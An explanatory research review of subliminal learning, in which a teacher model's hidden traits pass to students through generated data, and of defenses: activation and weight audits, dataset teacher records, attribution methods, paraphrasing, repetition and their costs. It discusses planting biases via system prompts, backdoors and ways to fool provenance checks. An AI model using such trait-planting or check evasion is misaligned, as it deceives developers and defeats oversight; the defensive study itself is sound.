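Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. To interpret this average, the researchers first inserted it into the model's processing of a short prompt and recorded which words the model predicted next. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the training added. With the average added, a student that had learned to love cats from number lists responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to write about a "cozy cat coffee".

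An agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and had to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The first agent gave answers detailed enough to score 4 or 5 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

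Most of those models had trained on documents containing false facts, and only one had acquired its trait from number lists. The agent identified that student's love of cats without asking it anything. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output probabilities, and found words such as "kitten" and "furry" for a cat-loving student. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trained a small network to find features that differ between two models, and found a feature that responded to both cat words and number lists like those in the training data. These three successes are weaker evidence than three independent ones, because they all concern a preference for cats. Minder and colleagues chose their student because it was the only public one with a reliable preference.

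The method probably works on preferences, since Blank and colleagues found that adding a student's average activation shift to the original model is enough to produce the preference. But the trace may be much weaker in ordinary students. In Minder and colleagues' tests on false facts, adding even one web text for every ten training documents reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Broad training for conversation left almost no trace. A student trained on 50,000 varied answers is closer to these cases than to the cat student.

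A reference student might help, because subtracting its activations cancels changes that both students share. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained 30 students from Qwen3-VL-8B, five for each of six traits (three animals and three colors), on 100,000 number lists per teacher. They then ranked 12,688 English words by how closely the model's internal representation of each word matched a student's average activation change. Without a reference, generic words such as "awesome" ranked highest, and the trait was never in the top ten. With the students of the other animals or colors as the reference, the trait was in the top ten for 26 of the 30 students. A developer who doesn't know the trait couldn't choose such well-matched references, so this result is closer to a best case.

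Comparing the datasets instead of the students has had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* ran the untrained model on biased and ordinary number lists and found no sign of the teacher's preferred animal in the activations or gradients. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* had more success searching for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. On examples selected to transmit a trait, at least one of three searches usually produced a prompt from which another model could guess the trait. Random examples almost always led to generic prompts. One search that found sycophancy also produced unrelated text about carbohydrates, so a developer would have to test each suggestion.

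### Reading the trait from the weights

Amjith and colleagues' weight lens doesn't run the student at all. It starts with the base model's representation of each candidate word, averaged over phrases such as "This is a cat", and subtracts the mean representation of the other candidates. Rescaled to length 1, this gives a direction $\hat\tau_w$ for word $w$. The lens then measures how much of the student's weight update points in that direction:

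$$s(w)=\sum_m \big\lVert \hat\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m\big\rVert^2.$$

The sum runs over the weight updates $\Delta W_m$ that write directly to the activations passed between layers. Suppose there is a single update with rows $(3,4)$ and $(0,1)$, and the directions for "cat" and "lamp" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The "cat" direction selects the first row and scores $3^2+4^2=25$. The "lamp" direction selects the second row and scores 1, so the lens would suggest "cat".

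The student's own trait ranked first among the 12,688 words for 24 of the 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, a closely related word ranked first, "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. The lens also worked with more flexible adapters. The trait was among the top ten words for all 12 students at rank 64 and for 10 of 12 at rank 256.

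The students' answers were far less informative. For each student, the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much more likely the student was to give them than the original model. The right answer came first for only 5 of 30 students, because related answers often gained more, such as "hawk" for students of eagle-loving teachers. Zhao and Zhong measured the same spillover. Comparing each student with a neutral student instead of the original model didn't help, but comparing it with students that had other traits of the same kind raised the number to 17. The weight lens ranked the right answer first for 25 students, using the same 30 options and no reference model.

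Some word always ranks first, even in a student without a trait, so deciding whether a trait exists still requires a reference. Amjith and colleagues compared each word's score with its average and spread over ten neutral students, and used the largest deviation as the student's overall score. A threshold that detected 90% of 54 students with traits flagged none of the neutral ones. The scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, although ten neutral students are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

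Weight comparisons may also be less sensitive to compression. In Masud and Shefa's experiment, both 4-bit methods preserved over 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning along its original direction, though one cut the behavioral gap by more than two thirds. Comparing weights can therefore reveal what the student learned, but it doesn't measure how often users will see the trait.

The activation method and the weight lens both require access to the student's internals and to the model it started from. Neither needs the teacher's internals, so a developer who fine-tunes an open model on a closed teacher's answers can use both. Someone who trains a student through a company's fine-tuning service usually receives no weights and can compare only answers, or output probabilities if the service provides them.

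### What if no word describes the trait?

A developer can use the weight lens without knowing the trait in advance, but the list of phrases it checks must include the trait. Amjith and colleagues could add phrases such as "polka dots", and a developer worried about secret loyalties could add the names of governments and companies. It is less clear what to add for a tendency to blackmail or a skill at counting letters, and nobody has tested the lens on either.

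Even simple dislikes were hard to identify. For 19 students whose teachers hated owls, cats or crimson, the hated thing never appeared among the top ten words, which instead included words such as "coward" and "stressful". A revised lens removed the direction of each top word before finding the next. With this change, the hated thing appeared within 20 words for 10 of the 19 students. A developer who saw "disgusting" at the top of the list would at least know to investigate.

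The prefix method of Talaei and colleagues needs no word list, because an auditing agent describes whatever the prefix amplifies. Their suspect models were students that had learned from a biased teacher's probabilities. Detection was still high, at 93%, after one of these students was trained further on math. With Qwen3 instead of Llama, detection was lower, at 40% for the preference for owls and 47% for the preference for Fanta. The researchers expect weaker results for backdoors and for more diffuse biases such as political framing.

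Madl tested a behavior not tied to any single word, a tendency to agree with users' false claims. The vocabulary scan detected that the student was unusual, but none of the words it flagged described the behavior, and removing their influence left the behavior unchanged. The scan also flagged a student with a backdoor, but it found only a general increase in words of compliance and nothing that identified the trigger.

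Finding that a student differs from reference students is useful even without knowing how it differs, if the reference students learned from a version of the same teacher that lacks the trait. The trait is then the only systematic difference. If the reference students learned from an unrelated teacher, almost every student would look unusual, and the developer would have little reason to reject the data until someone identified the difference.

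## What should a dataset record about its teacher?

Several of these defenses work only if the person training the student knows which model wrote the data. A useful record identifies the exact teacher of each example and describes the conditions under which it wrote the responses. Existing documentation standards have room for this information but rarely require it. Readers can often check from the text which model family wrote a dataset, but this doesn't show whether the teacher had an unwanted trait.

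### What does a record make possible?

The simplest use is choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's, which keeps out some traits.

A record also helps when a teacher's trait becomes known later. Suppose researchers discover that one release of a popular model denies certain historical facts. If every dataset named its teachers and their versions, a developer could find the affected datasets with a simple search. The search would have to cover ancestors too, because publishers often build new datasets from old ones. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang et al., 2026) traced the sources of 83 popular fine-tuning datasets and found a network of 430 datasets with 971 links. The study was looking for leaked test questions, but traits could spread in the same way. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 37.95% of the questions in the Omni-Math benchmark from its sources, although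 its builders hadn't explicitly included that benchmark.

Finally, a record lets other people rebuild the data for comparison. If it includes a suspicious system prompt, an auditor can have the same teacher answer the same questions without that system prompt, then train one student on each version of the data. The teacher without the system prompt is the ideal reference teacher for a differential audit.

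### Which fields matter?

Here is a record for an invented dataset with two teachers, one whose weights anyone can download and one available only through its developer's interface:

```yaml
prompts: 30,000 questions written by volunteers
teachers:
  A:
    model: heron-12b-chat, release 2026-05-14
    weights_sha256: 5c1e07...b94d
    base_model: heron-12b-base
    provider: run by the publisher, 16-bit weights
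    system_prompt: "Answer as briefly as you can."
    sampling: temperature 0.8, at most 400 tokens
    dates: 2026-09-02 to 2026-09-04
  B:
    model: osprey-large-2026-08-11
    weights_sha256: unavailable
    base_model: undisclosed
    provider: the developer's own interface
    system_prompt: none
    sampling: temperature 1.0, at most 400 tokens
    dates: 2026-09-05 to 2026-09-11
filters: teacher B, as judge, removed 611 wrong answers
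paraphraser: none
columns: id, prompt, response, teacher
```

The teacher model's name should include its version. *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories* (2025) recommends a dated name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125" over "gpt-3.5", because a developer can change the model behind a generic name. A hash, which is a checksum of the weight files, lets an auditor confirm that a downloaded copy is the model on record. Hosted models have no public hash, so the dates matter more for them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to report the exact version, settings and date, and recommends that they also report checksums and any compression of the weights.

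The system prompt matters as much as the model, because it was the only source of the bias in Draganov and colleagues' attack. The sampling settings are mainly useful for rebuilding the data. Temperature, for instance, controls how often the teacher picks less likely words.

A dataset should record the provider of its teacher model, because a provider may not be running the model it advertises, and the dataset's builder could then record the wrong teacher without knowing it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 academic papers that used 17 unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, each offering a named model, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with those of known models. Such checks can be wrong, but other results were also suspicious. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash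 answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's interface but only about 37% through the resellers.

A provider can also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response reveals this. If a provider sent 10% of 20,000 requests to a cheaper model, 2,000 responses would come from a teacher missing from the record.

If a model filtered or paraphrased the data, the dataset needs to record the same details about that model as about the teacher. A paraphraser can pass on its own preferences, and selecting examples was enough to plant traits in earlier experiments. It also helps to record who wrote the prompts and to keep the examples the filter removed, so an auditor can see what the filter changed.

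If a mixed dataset records the teacher of each example, a later user can measure one teacher's share of the data, or regenerate that teacher's responses and keep the rest. This label should be in a separate column that the student never sees, because of the contrast effect that Clarke and colleagues found.

These details take little space. In a few lines, the appendix to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) lists the generating model (Mistral-Instruct-7b-v0.1), its temperature (0.7) and a filter that removed documents that were far too short or too long.

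### What do publishers record now?

In a survey of software-engineering researchers reported in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), 82% stressed the importance of giving the exact model version, and 69% considered the full prompt essential.

In practice, Li and colleagues found information about datasets' sources scattered across papers, repository pages and blog posts, rarely in a standard format. They needed a team of language-model agents to collect it. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the documentation of code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Dataset cards, the descriptions that accompany published datasets, averaged 1.58, compared with 2.47 for technical papers. These scores suggest that anyone looking for a dataset's teacher should read the paper as well as the card, though they cover much more than teachers and don't show how often cards omit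 one.

Hosting sites make little effort to collect this information. The example metadata in Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* has entries for language, license, tags and tasks, but none for the model that generated the data. Publishers can describe the teacher in the card's free text, but a search program would have trouble finding it there reliably. Adding an optional field might not help much. Hugging Face has an optional field for carbon emissions, but *ES-Trace* found it in none of the 26 model cards it examined, even though some of the technical papers reported emissions.

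Croissant, an existing standard for describing datasets in a form that programs can read, would be a better format for the sample record. Version 1.1, set out in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), supports file hashes, links to source datasets and a column naming the person or program responsible for each row. Almost everything in the record could go into this format. But it requires only basics such as the name, license, creator and files. According to MIT's guide to a tool that writes this metadata, version 1.0 of Croissant's separate vocabulary for responsible AI has no term for whether a dataset contains synthetic data, so the tool's developers had to add their own.

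NeurIPS, a major conference, required Croissant metadata for datasets submitted to its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, the track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), warned authors that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset without the responsible-AI fields. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* has a yes-or-no entry for synthetic data and encourages authors who choose "yes" to name the generator, its version and the prompting strategy. These rules don't affect the many datasets never submitted to the conference.

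The European Union requires companies that sell or release general-purpose models, but not dataset publishers, to publish a summary of their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). If a company generated synthetic data for its model, it must name any general-purpose models on the market that it used to do so. It doesn't have to give system prompts, settings or dates. The form also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", so a company might argue that it needn't mention a paraphraser.

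The form has a larger gap for synthetic datasets that a company downloads. These go in the section on public datasets, which doesn't require the company to name the teacher. The company must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 30 billion tokens. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to one billion, so the company could cover that dataset with a general description. If two companies trained on the same QwQ-32B responses, only the one that generated them would have to name QwQ-32B.

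Compliance was poor at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. The number may have risen since the Commission's enforcement powers began that August.

### Where do records fail?

A record is only a declaration, so an attacker can name a respected teacher and leave out the system prompt that planted the trait. Even if every entry is true, the record doesn't remove anything from the data, and it can't include a warning about a trait that nobody has discovered.

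Accurate records also get lost when publishers merge datasets. Fast-Math-R1-SFT combined OpenR1-Math-220k with a larger dataset that already contained it. Li and colleagues traced a redundancy rate of 46.48% in open-instruct-v1 to similar overlap. Publishers who don't notice they have included the same data twice are unlikely to know every teacher that generated it.

Longer chains of datasets are more likely to have gaps in their teacher records. The math datasets that Li and colleagues traced had an average depth of 2.92, or about three generations. If each of three publishers had a 90% chance of recording its teachers fully, the record for the whole chain would be complete only about 73% of the time. Li and colleagues' agents can't fill such gaps, because they reconstruct the links from what publishers wrote down. Keeping the teacher column through every merge would help more than describing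 the final dataset better.

### Can a reader verify the declared teacher?

Models write in recognizable ways, so a reader can check whether a dataset's text matches its declared teacher. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that a fairly simple classifier can identify the source of a text very accurately when it was trained on similar text. Models and subjects absent from its training data are harder to recognize.

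Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, developed a method called ATLAS for this purpose. It trains a small add-on $c_k$ to a language model for each family $k$, such as GPT or Claude, so that the model becomes good at predicting that family's text. In the simplest version, it assigns a text with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to the family whose add-on predicts it best:

$$\hat k = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},c_k).$$

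The full version limits the influence of any one token, so a few unusual words can't determine the result. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) instead trained classifiers on features such as word choice, grammar, formatting and meaning.

| Test | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, familiar versions and subjects | 99.7% | 20% |
| ATLAS, new subjects | 98.0% | 20% |
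| ATLAS, new versions | 84.3% | 20% |
| ATLAS, new versions and subjects | 74.3% | 20% |
| Modarres and colleagues, eight models from different families | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| The same, after another model paraphrased the text | 71.9% | 12.5% |
| The same, original text from rewriting tasks | 35.9% | 12.5% |
| Modarres and colleagues, pairs of Llama models | 61–72% | 50% |

These figures are for single texts, and a reader with a whole dataset can do better. Suppose a publisher claims that one model wrote everything, when a model from another family actually wrote 10% of it. At 74.3% accuracy, with errors spread evenly over the four other families, the method would assign about 13.2% of the texts to that second family, compared with 6.4% if the claim were true. A thousand texts would be enough to show the difference, provided the reader knew the usual error rate. But only about 56% of the texts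 assigned to the second family would actually come from it, so the method can't reliably fill in a missing teacher column.

The low score on rewriting tasks suggests that instruction data can be hard to attribute. When a prompt determines most of the answer, the model's habits have less effect on the text. The terse answers in Draganov and colleagues' datasets would probably be hard to attribute for the same reason, as would number lists.

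The list of candidates can also mislead the reader. When Ko and colleagues gave ATLAS only GPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from, it attributed 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude. ATLAS could also reject all three families, but it did so for at most 0.4% of the texts from any of the seven recent models in that test. A reader could therefore accept a false claim that Claude wrote a dataset. An attacker might cause this error on purpose. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that someone can fine-tune a weaker model to pass this kind of check.

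If a model has no training record, an investigator can look for signs of its teacher in the model's answers. In 2025, *Who Taught You That?* used part-of-speech patterns to identify teachers and scored well above chance, though with much room for improvement. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compared such patterns across many responses. They correctly named DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher behind all 12 tested models descended from its students, even though other groups had trained those models further. Such a test could reveal that a supposedly independent student had already learned from the suspect teacher.

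None of these methods can confirm the most important part of a record, because a biased teacher and its clean original belong to the same model family. Modarres and colleagues varied the strength of a LoRA adapter and found that neighboring versions of a Llama model were almost impossible to tell apart. A system prompt that adds a mild preference might change a model's writing just as little.

For a teacher with public weights, a complete record allows a more specific test. *API-TAIL* describes a way to check hosted models by measuring how surprising each response is under the claimed model:

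$$z = \frac{s-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}.$$

Here $s$ is the response's surprisal, which is higher for less likely text, and $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation for the model's own responses at temperature $T$. If typical responses have a surprisal of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a response at 135 scores 3.5 and probably came from something else. An auditor could run the same calculation on a published dataset, using the recorded weights, system prompt and temperature. In principle, a hidden system prompt would raise the average score slightly over thousands of responses. Filtering also changes the average, so the auditor would first have to apply the recorded filters to fresh responses from the declared teacher.

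## What do the defenses cost in capability and money?

Developers train a model on a teacher's data to give it a skill, so a defense that removes the skill along with the trait is useless to them. In the most complete comparison so far, two defenses greatly reduced an inherited preference without clearly lowering mathematics performance. Others either kept the skill but left much of the trait, or reduced the trait but damaged the skill. Money is a smaller obstacle. At late-2026 prices, most ways of treating a 50,000-example dataset add less than \$40, though testing whether the treatment worked can cost several hundred dollars.

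### Why isn't it enough to measure the trait?

A defense can limit the transfer of a trait simply by limiting what the student learns. Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on data from a teacher with a favorite animal. Within ten steps, the student's math accuracy fell from 40% to between 15% and 25%, apparently because it had started copying the teacher's long style of reasoning before it could reason that way reliably. Its preference for the animal had risen from 1% to only about 4%, and it reached 34% by the end of training. Someone who stopped after ten steps and measured only the preference could claim to have blocked about 90% of the transfer, but the student would have been worse at math than before training.

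A useful comparison therefore has two axes, the trait acquired and the skill gained. Residual transmission covers the first. For the second, let $a_0$, $a_u$ and $a_d$ be the accuracy of the untrained, undefended and defended students. The share of the skill gain that the defense keeps is

$$K = \frac{a_d-a_0}{a_u-a_0}.$$

One defense is clearly better than another if it leaves less of the trait and keeps at least as much of the skill. If it leaves less of both, the developer has to decide whether the reduction in the trait justifies the loss of skill.

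The formula requires the student's score before distillation, which distillation studies often omit. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, added this score to an earlier experiment on five math benchmarks and found that most students had become worse at math after distillation. When this happens, $K$ is meaningless and the best defense is not to train on the data.

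### One dataset, four kinds of defense

Prasanna and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher and Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model that was weaker at math, as the student. A system prompt gave the teacher a preference for owls, wolves or elephants. The teacher answered a mixture of Alpaca prompts (60%) and olympiad math problems (40%), because the math solutions alone passed on too little of the preference to study. The researchers removed every answer that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, or that a judge flagged. The "undefended" student therefore already had two defenses, a content filter and a base model unrelated to the teacher's, but it still named the teacher's animal 34% of the time.

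Each student trained for 1,000 steps, with 16 examples per step. The results are averages over the three animals. The comparison had no clean control, so the last two columns use the untrained student as the baseline for both trait and skill.

| Training data | Names the animal | Math accuracy | Trait remaining | Skill gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 1% | 40% | | |
| 16,000 examples, used once | 34% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
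| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% | 64% | 103% |
| Responses paraphrased in chunks | 11% | 73% | 30% | 89% |
| Responses paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| 1,000 examples, used 16 times | 2% | About 77% | 3% | About 100% |

Repeating a small set of examples did best. The researchers also tried 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 examples, always with the same number of training steps, and accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of examples decreased. The student that saw 4,000 examples four times had the highest accuracy. With 8 or 16 repetitions, the preference first rose and then declined. Like Feng and colleagues, Prasanna and colleagues suspect that memorizing particular wordings replaces learning the pattern behind them.

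The student model did the paraphrasing. When it reworded whole responses, it often shortened the teacher's long solutions and dropped much of the reasoning that made them worth copying. Having it paraphrase about 1,400 characters at a time largely solved this. A stronger paraphraser might preserve more of the teacher's skill.

The table understates the loss from whole-response paraphrasing. The untrained student left out the required answer tags on 19% of problems, and counting untagged answers raises its accuracy from 40% to 46%. Almost all the trained students used the tags, so about 15% of the undefended student's apparent improvement came from formatting. With 46% as the baseline, whole-response paraphrasing kept about 23% of the real gain, and paraphrasing in chunks kept 87%.

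Paraphrasing the prompts didn't reduce the student's skill, since it left the teacher's solutions unchanged, but it removed only about a third of the preference. Even that reduction is a little surprising, because changing the prompt should mainly disrupt patterns specific to a shared base model, and this teacher and student didn't share one. Each average covers only three animals, so some of the 12-point drop could be noise.

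The third kind of defense replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's data with answers from the student model, which had no animal preference. As the share of these answers rose, the new student learned less of both the preference and the math. Because the protection came with this loss of skill, Prasanna and colleagues conclude that the method was no better than using the teacher's data alone.

Finally, they tried inoculation with five training prompts of increasing precision, and compared them with a generic assistant prompt:

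1. Meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text
2. A statement that the model loves animals in general
3. A statement that it loves a fictional animal, such as Hedwig the owl
4. The animal's name three times
5. A statement that it loves the animal

None of these prompts meaningfully changed the gain in math. The meaningless text, which served as the irrelevant-prompt control, was not enough to hide the preference. The preference fell as the prompt came closer to naming it, and only precise prompts worked well. But the fifth prompt is a short version of the system prompt that gave the teacher its preference, so a developer who suspected only that something was wrong with the teacher could not have written it.

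### How far can a developer rely on this comparison?

Prasanna and colleagues are unsure whether repetition would also block misalignment, because the only trait they tested was a favorite animal and they don't know why repetition works. They considered misaligned teachers but found them too poor at math to pass on much skill. Every teacher got its preference from a prompt, and none of the models used opaque reasoning, which might carry a trait in other ways.

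The math solutions in the mixture also taught the skill, while the chat answers passed on most of the preference. A defense that mainly affected what the student learned from chat could therefore show no loss of capability in this test. The researchers don't expect a more realistic mixture to change the outcome. However, Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher passed on its trait through correct technical answers, where skill and trait are harder to separate.

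The math test included only problems that the teacher had solved, which made the difference between the untrained and trained students easier to see. The percentages therefore measure how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired, and they would be lower on a normal selection of olympiad problems.

Other studies measure both trait reduction and capability loss for a single defense, as Yanagisawa and colleagues did for liminal training. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far a student could move during training along a direction associated with the trait. This reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. The result supports the idea that a developer can block misbehavior without blocking the skill, but the method requires a direction calibrated to a known trait and control over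 training.

### What work does each defense add?

Most ways of treating the data need only its text. A judge reads each example once. A paraphraser reads each response and writes another of about the same length, so it processes more text than a trusted model that answers the prompt from scratch. Using fewer examples reduces the work of generating and judging them, but the number of training steps stays the same because the examples are repeated. Together AI's fine-tuning service charges for every token processed, according to its *Pricing* page, so a repeated example costs as much to train on as a new one.

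Some changes to training require more access to the models. Inoculation only adds a sentence to each example, but liminal training needs the original model's probabilities at every token. A consensus of four sources needs four fine-tuned copies running together to write each response, so a developer can't build it from ordinary text interfaces.

The main cost of an audit is the extra training runs. A differential audit with three students for each of two teachers needs six students, one of which can be the model the developer wanted anyway. Reading a trait from the weights needs fewer runs, but the developer must be able to download the student's weight changes. According to Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026), users of Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, can export them.

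### A budget for 50,000 examples

In the small experiment described earlier, which tested whether a Qwen student would inherit Gemma's distress, generating 20,000 responses cost about \$3 and one epoch of training cost about \$30. The prompts averaged about 150 tokens and the responses about 900.

At the same lengths, 50,000 examples contain 7.5 million prompt tokens and 45 million response tokens. The budget below uses these prices:

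- **Generation:** Yotta Labs (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at \$0.15 per million input tokens and \$0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours.
- **Judging:** Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at \$0.05 and \$0.25 for work submitted in batches.
- **Training:** Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3.5-9B-Base at \$1.463 per million training tokens.

Generating the responses then costs $7.5\times0.15+45\times0.60$, or about \$28. Training on all 52.5 million tokens once costs about \$77. If the judge's instructions take 250 tokens and its verdict takes 50, judging every example costs about \$4. The total is about \$109 before any further defense.

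| Defense | Extra work | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | Reads every example in place of Haiku | +\$74 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 50,000 short rewrites | +\$8 |
| Paraphrased responses | 50,000 long rewrites | +\$37 |
| Full regeneration | 50,000 new responses | +\$28 |
| Targeted swap of 5% | A second judging pass and 2,500 new responses | +\$5 |
| Inoculation | 15 more tokens per example | +\$1 |
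| 3,125 examples, used 16 times | None | −\$30 |
| Differential audit, three students per teacher | A reference dataset, five more training runs and 1,580 answers per student | +\$419 |

The rewriting and regeneration figures assume a model with the same prices as V4.1 Flash. Whether V4.1 Flash is a suitable trusted model depends on the trait. A stronger model costs more. Regenerating everything with V4 Pro would cost about \$94 at the off-peak prices in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Regeneration costs less than paraphrasing the responses, so the only good reason to paraphrase is to keep knowledge from the original teacher.

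Liminal training is missing from the table because its price depends on the service. Thinking Machines charges the same rate for a training calculation that only reads the data as for one that also updates the student. Running the original model alongside the student could therefore almost double the \$77, if the service provides the probabilities the method needs.

With long reasoning traces that bring responses to 10,000 tokens, generation would cost about \$301 and one epoch of training about \$742. Cutting the dataset to 3,125 examples would reduce the generation cost to about \$19, but training for 16 epochs would still cost about \$742.

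These prices also leave out people's time, which can easily cost more than the computing. If a judge flags 1% of the examples and a person spends a minute reading each flagged one, the review takes more than eight hours.

### What can a small open project afford?

A volunteer project that can pay \$109 to build and try out its dataset can usually afford to judge it, reword its prompts or regenerate its responses. According to Huynh, Thinking Machines gives new users \$150 in credit, enough for almost two of the training runs in this budget. Renting a GPU can be even cheaper. Huynh estimates that LoRA training of an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented GPU costs \$0.09 per million tokens, but the figure assumes the GPU stays busy, and Huynh's employer rents out GPUs. A project that wants full fine-tuning, which tends to transfer less of a trait, would have to rent hardware because Thinking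 Machines' Tinker offers only LoRA.

The differential audit is harder to afford, but the project could cut the cost to about \$105 by training all six students on 10,000 examples each. However, fewer distinct examples may transmit too little of the trait for the audit to detect. Several projects that use the same teacher could instead share one larger audit.

Testing whether a defense works costs more than applying it. A test with three undefended students, three defended ones and three clean controls would take nine training runs, or about \$691 at these prices, and would show only whether the defense works against the planted trait. So a small project is better off choosing a defense that other researchers have tested and spending the rest of its budget on looking for traits in its own data.

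Someone repeating an older test may also have to pay for hosting if the provider has retired the models. In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired the Qwen teacher and the Llama student that Prasanna and colleagues used in their comparison. A project that plans to repeat its audits should choose a base model it can download and keep.

### When does a smaller dataset or a weaker teacher cost the most skill?

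For long reasoning, training on a small dataset may not reduce capability. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 steps, with one example per step. A student that saw 1,600 examples 32 times averaged about 39% on two sets of competition math problems and a set of graduate-level science questions, while one that saw 51,200 examples once averaged 17%. A large part of the difference came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. Students trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

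Too much repetition can still lower scores. Qwen3-4B scored 29.1% after eight passes through 6,400 examples, but only 12.4% after 128 passes through 400. Kopiczko and colleagues found that gains level off once the student has memorized its training data, so a developer can watch for that point. They didn't measure any inherited traits, and the best number of passes for skill may differ from the best number for suppressing a trait.

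Their tests also reward a way of working that a student can learn from a few hundred good demonstrations. A small dataset should reduce performance more when the skill consists of many separate things, such as facts, languages or the quirks of a programming library, because repeating one example doesn't teach the others. Neither comparison tested this. Small datasets also pose a problem for publishers, because users can combine several from the same teacher and end up with many distinct examples.

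Using a weaker trusted teacher reduces a student's performance slightly when training is short and much more when it is long. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions from either an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher or a 0.6-billion-parameter one. With 6,400 training steps, the best students averaged 26.1% with the strong teacher and 21.6% with the weak one. With 25,600 steps, the best students averaged 35.5% and 20.8%, respectively. A developer who tests a trusted teacher in a short pilot could therefore badly underestimate the loss in capability from a longer training run.

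The student's size matters too. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters on 11 reasoning tasks where distillation helped. On eight of them, the smallest students showed signs of learning better from the smaller teacher, but most of these results came from single runs with small test sets. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples.

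Using a weaker teacher should therefore reduce the student's capability most on problems that only the stronger teacher can solve. Keeping the suspect teacher's answers to those problems could let the trait back in, but the trusted model's failed attempts may be a good substitute. In another of Kopiczko and colleagues' tests, students trained only on solutions with wrong final answers did about as well as students trained only on correct ones, perhaps because the wrong solutions came from harder problems. The 8-billion-parameter teacher produced those wrong solutions, so it is unclear whether a much weaker model's mistakes would be as useful.
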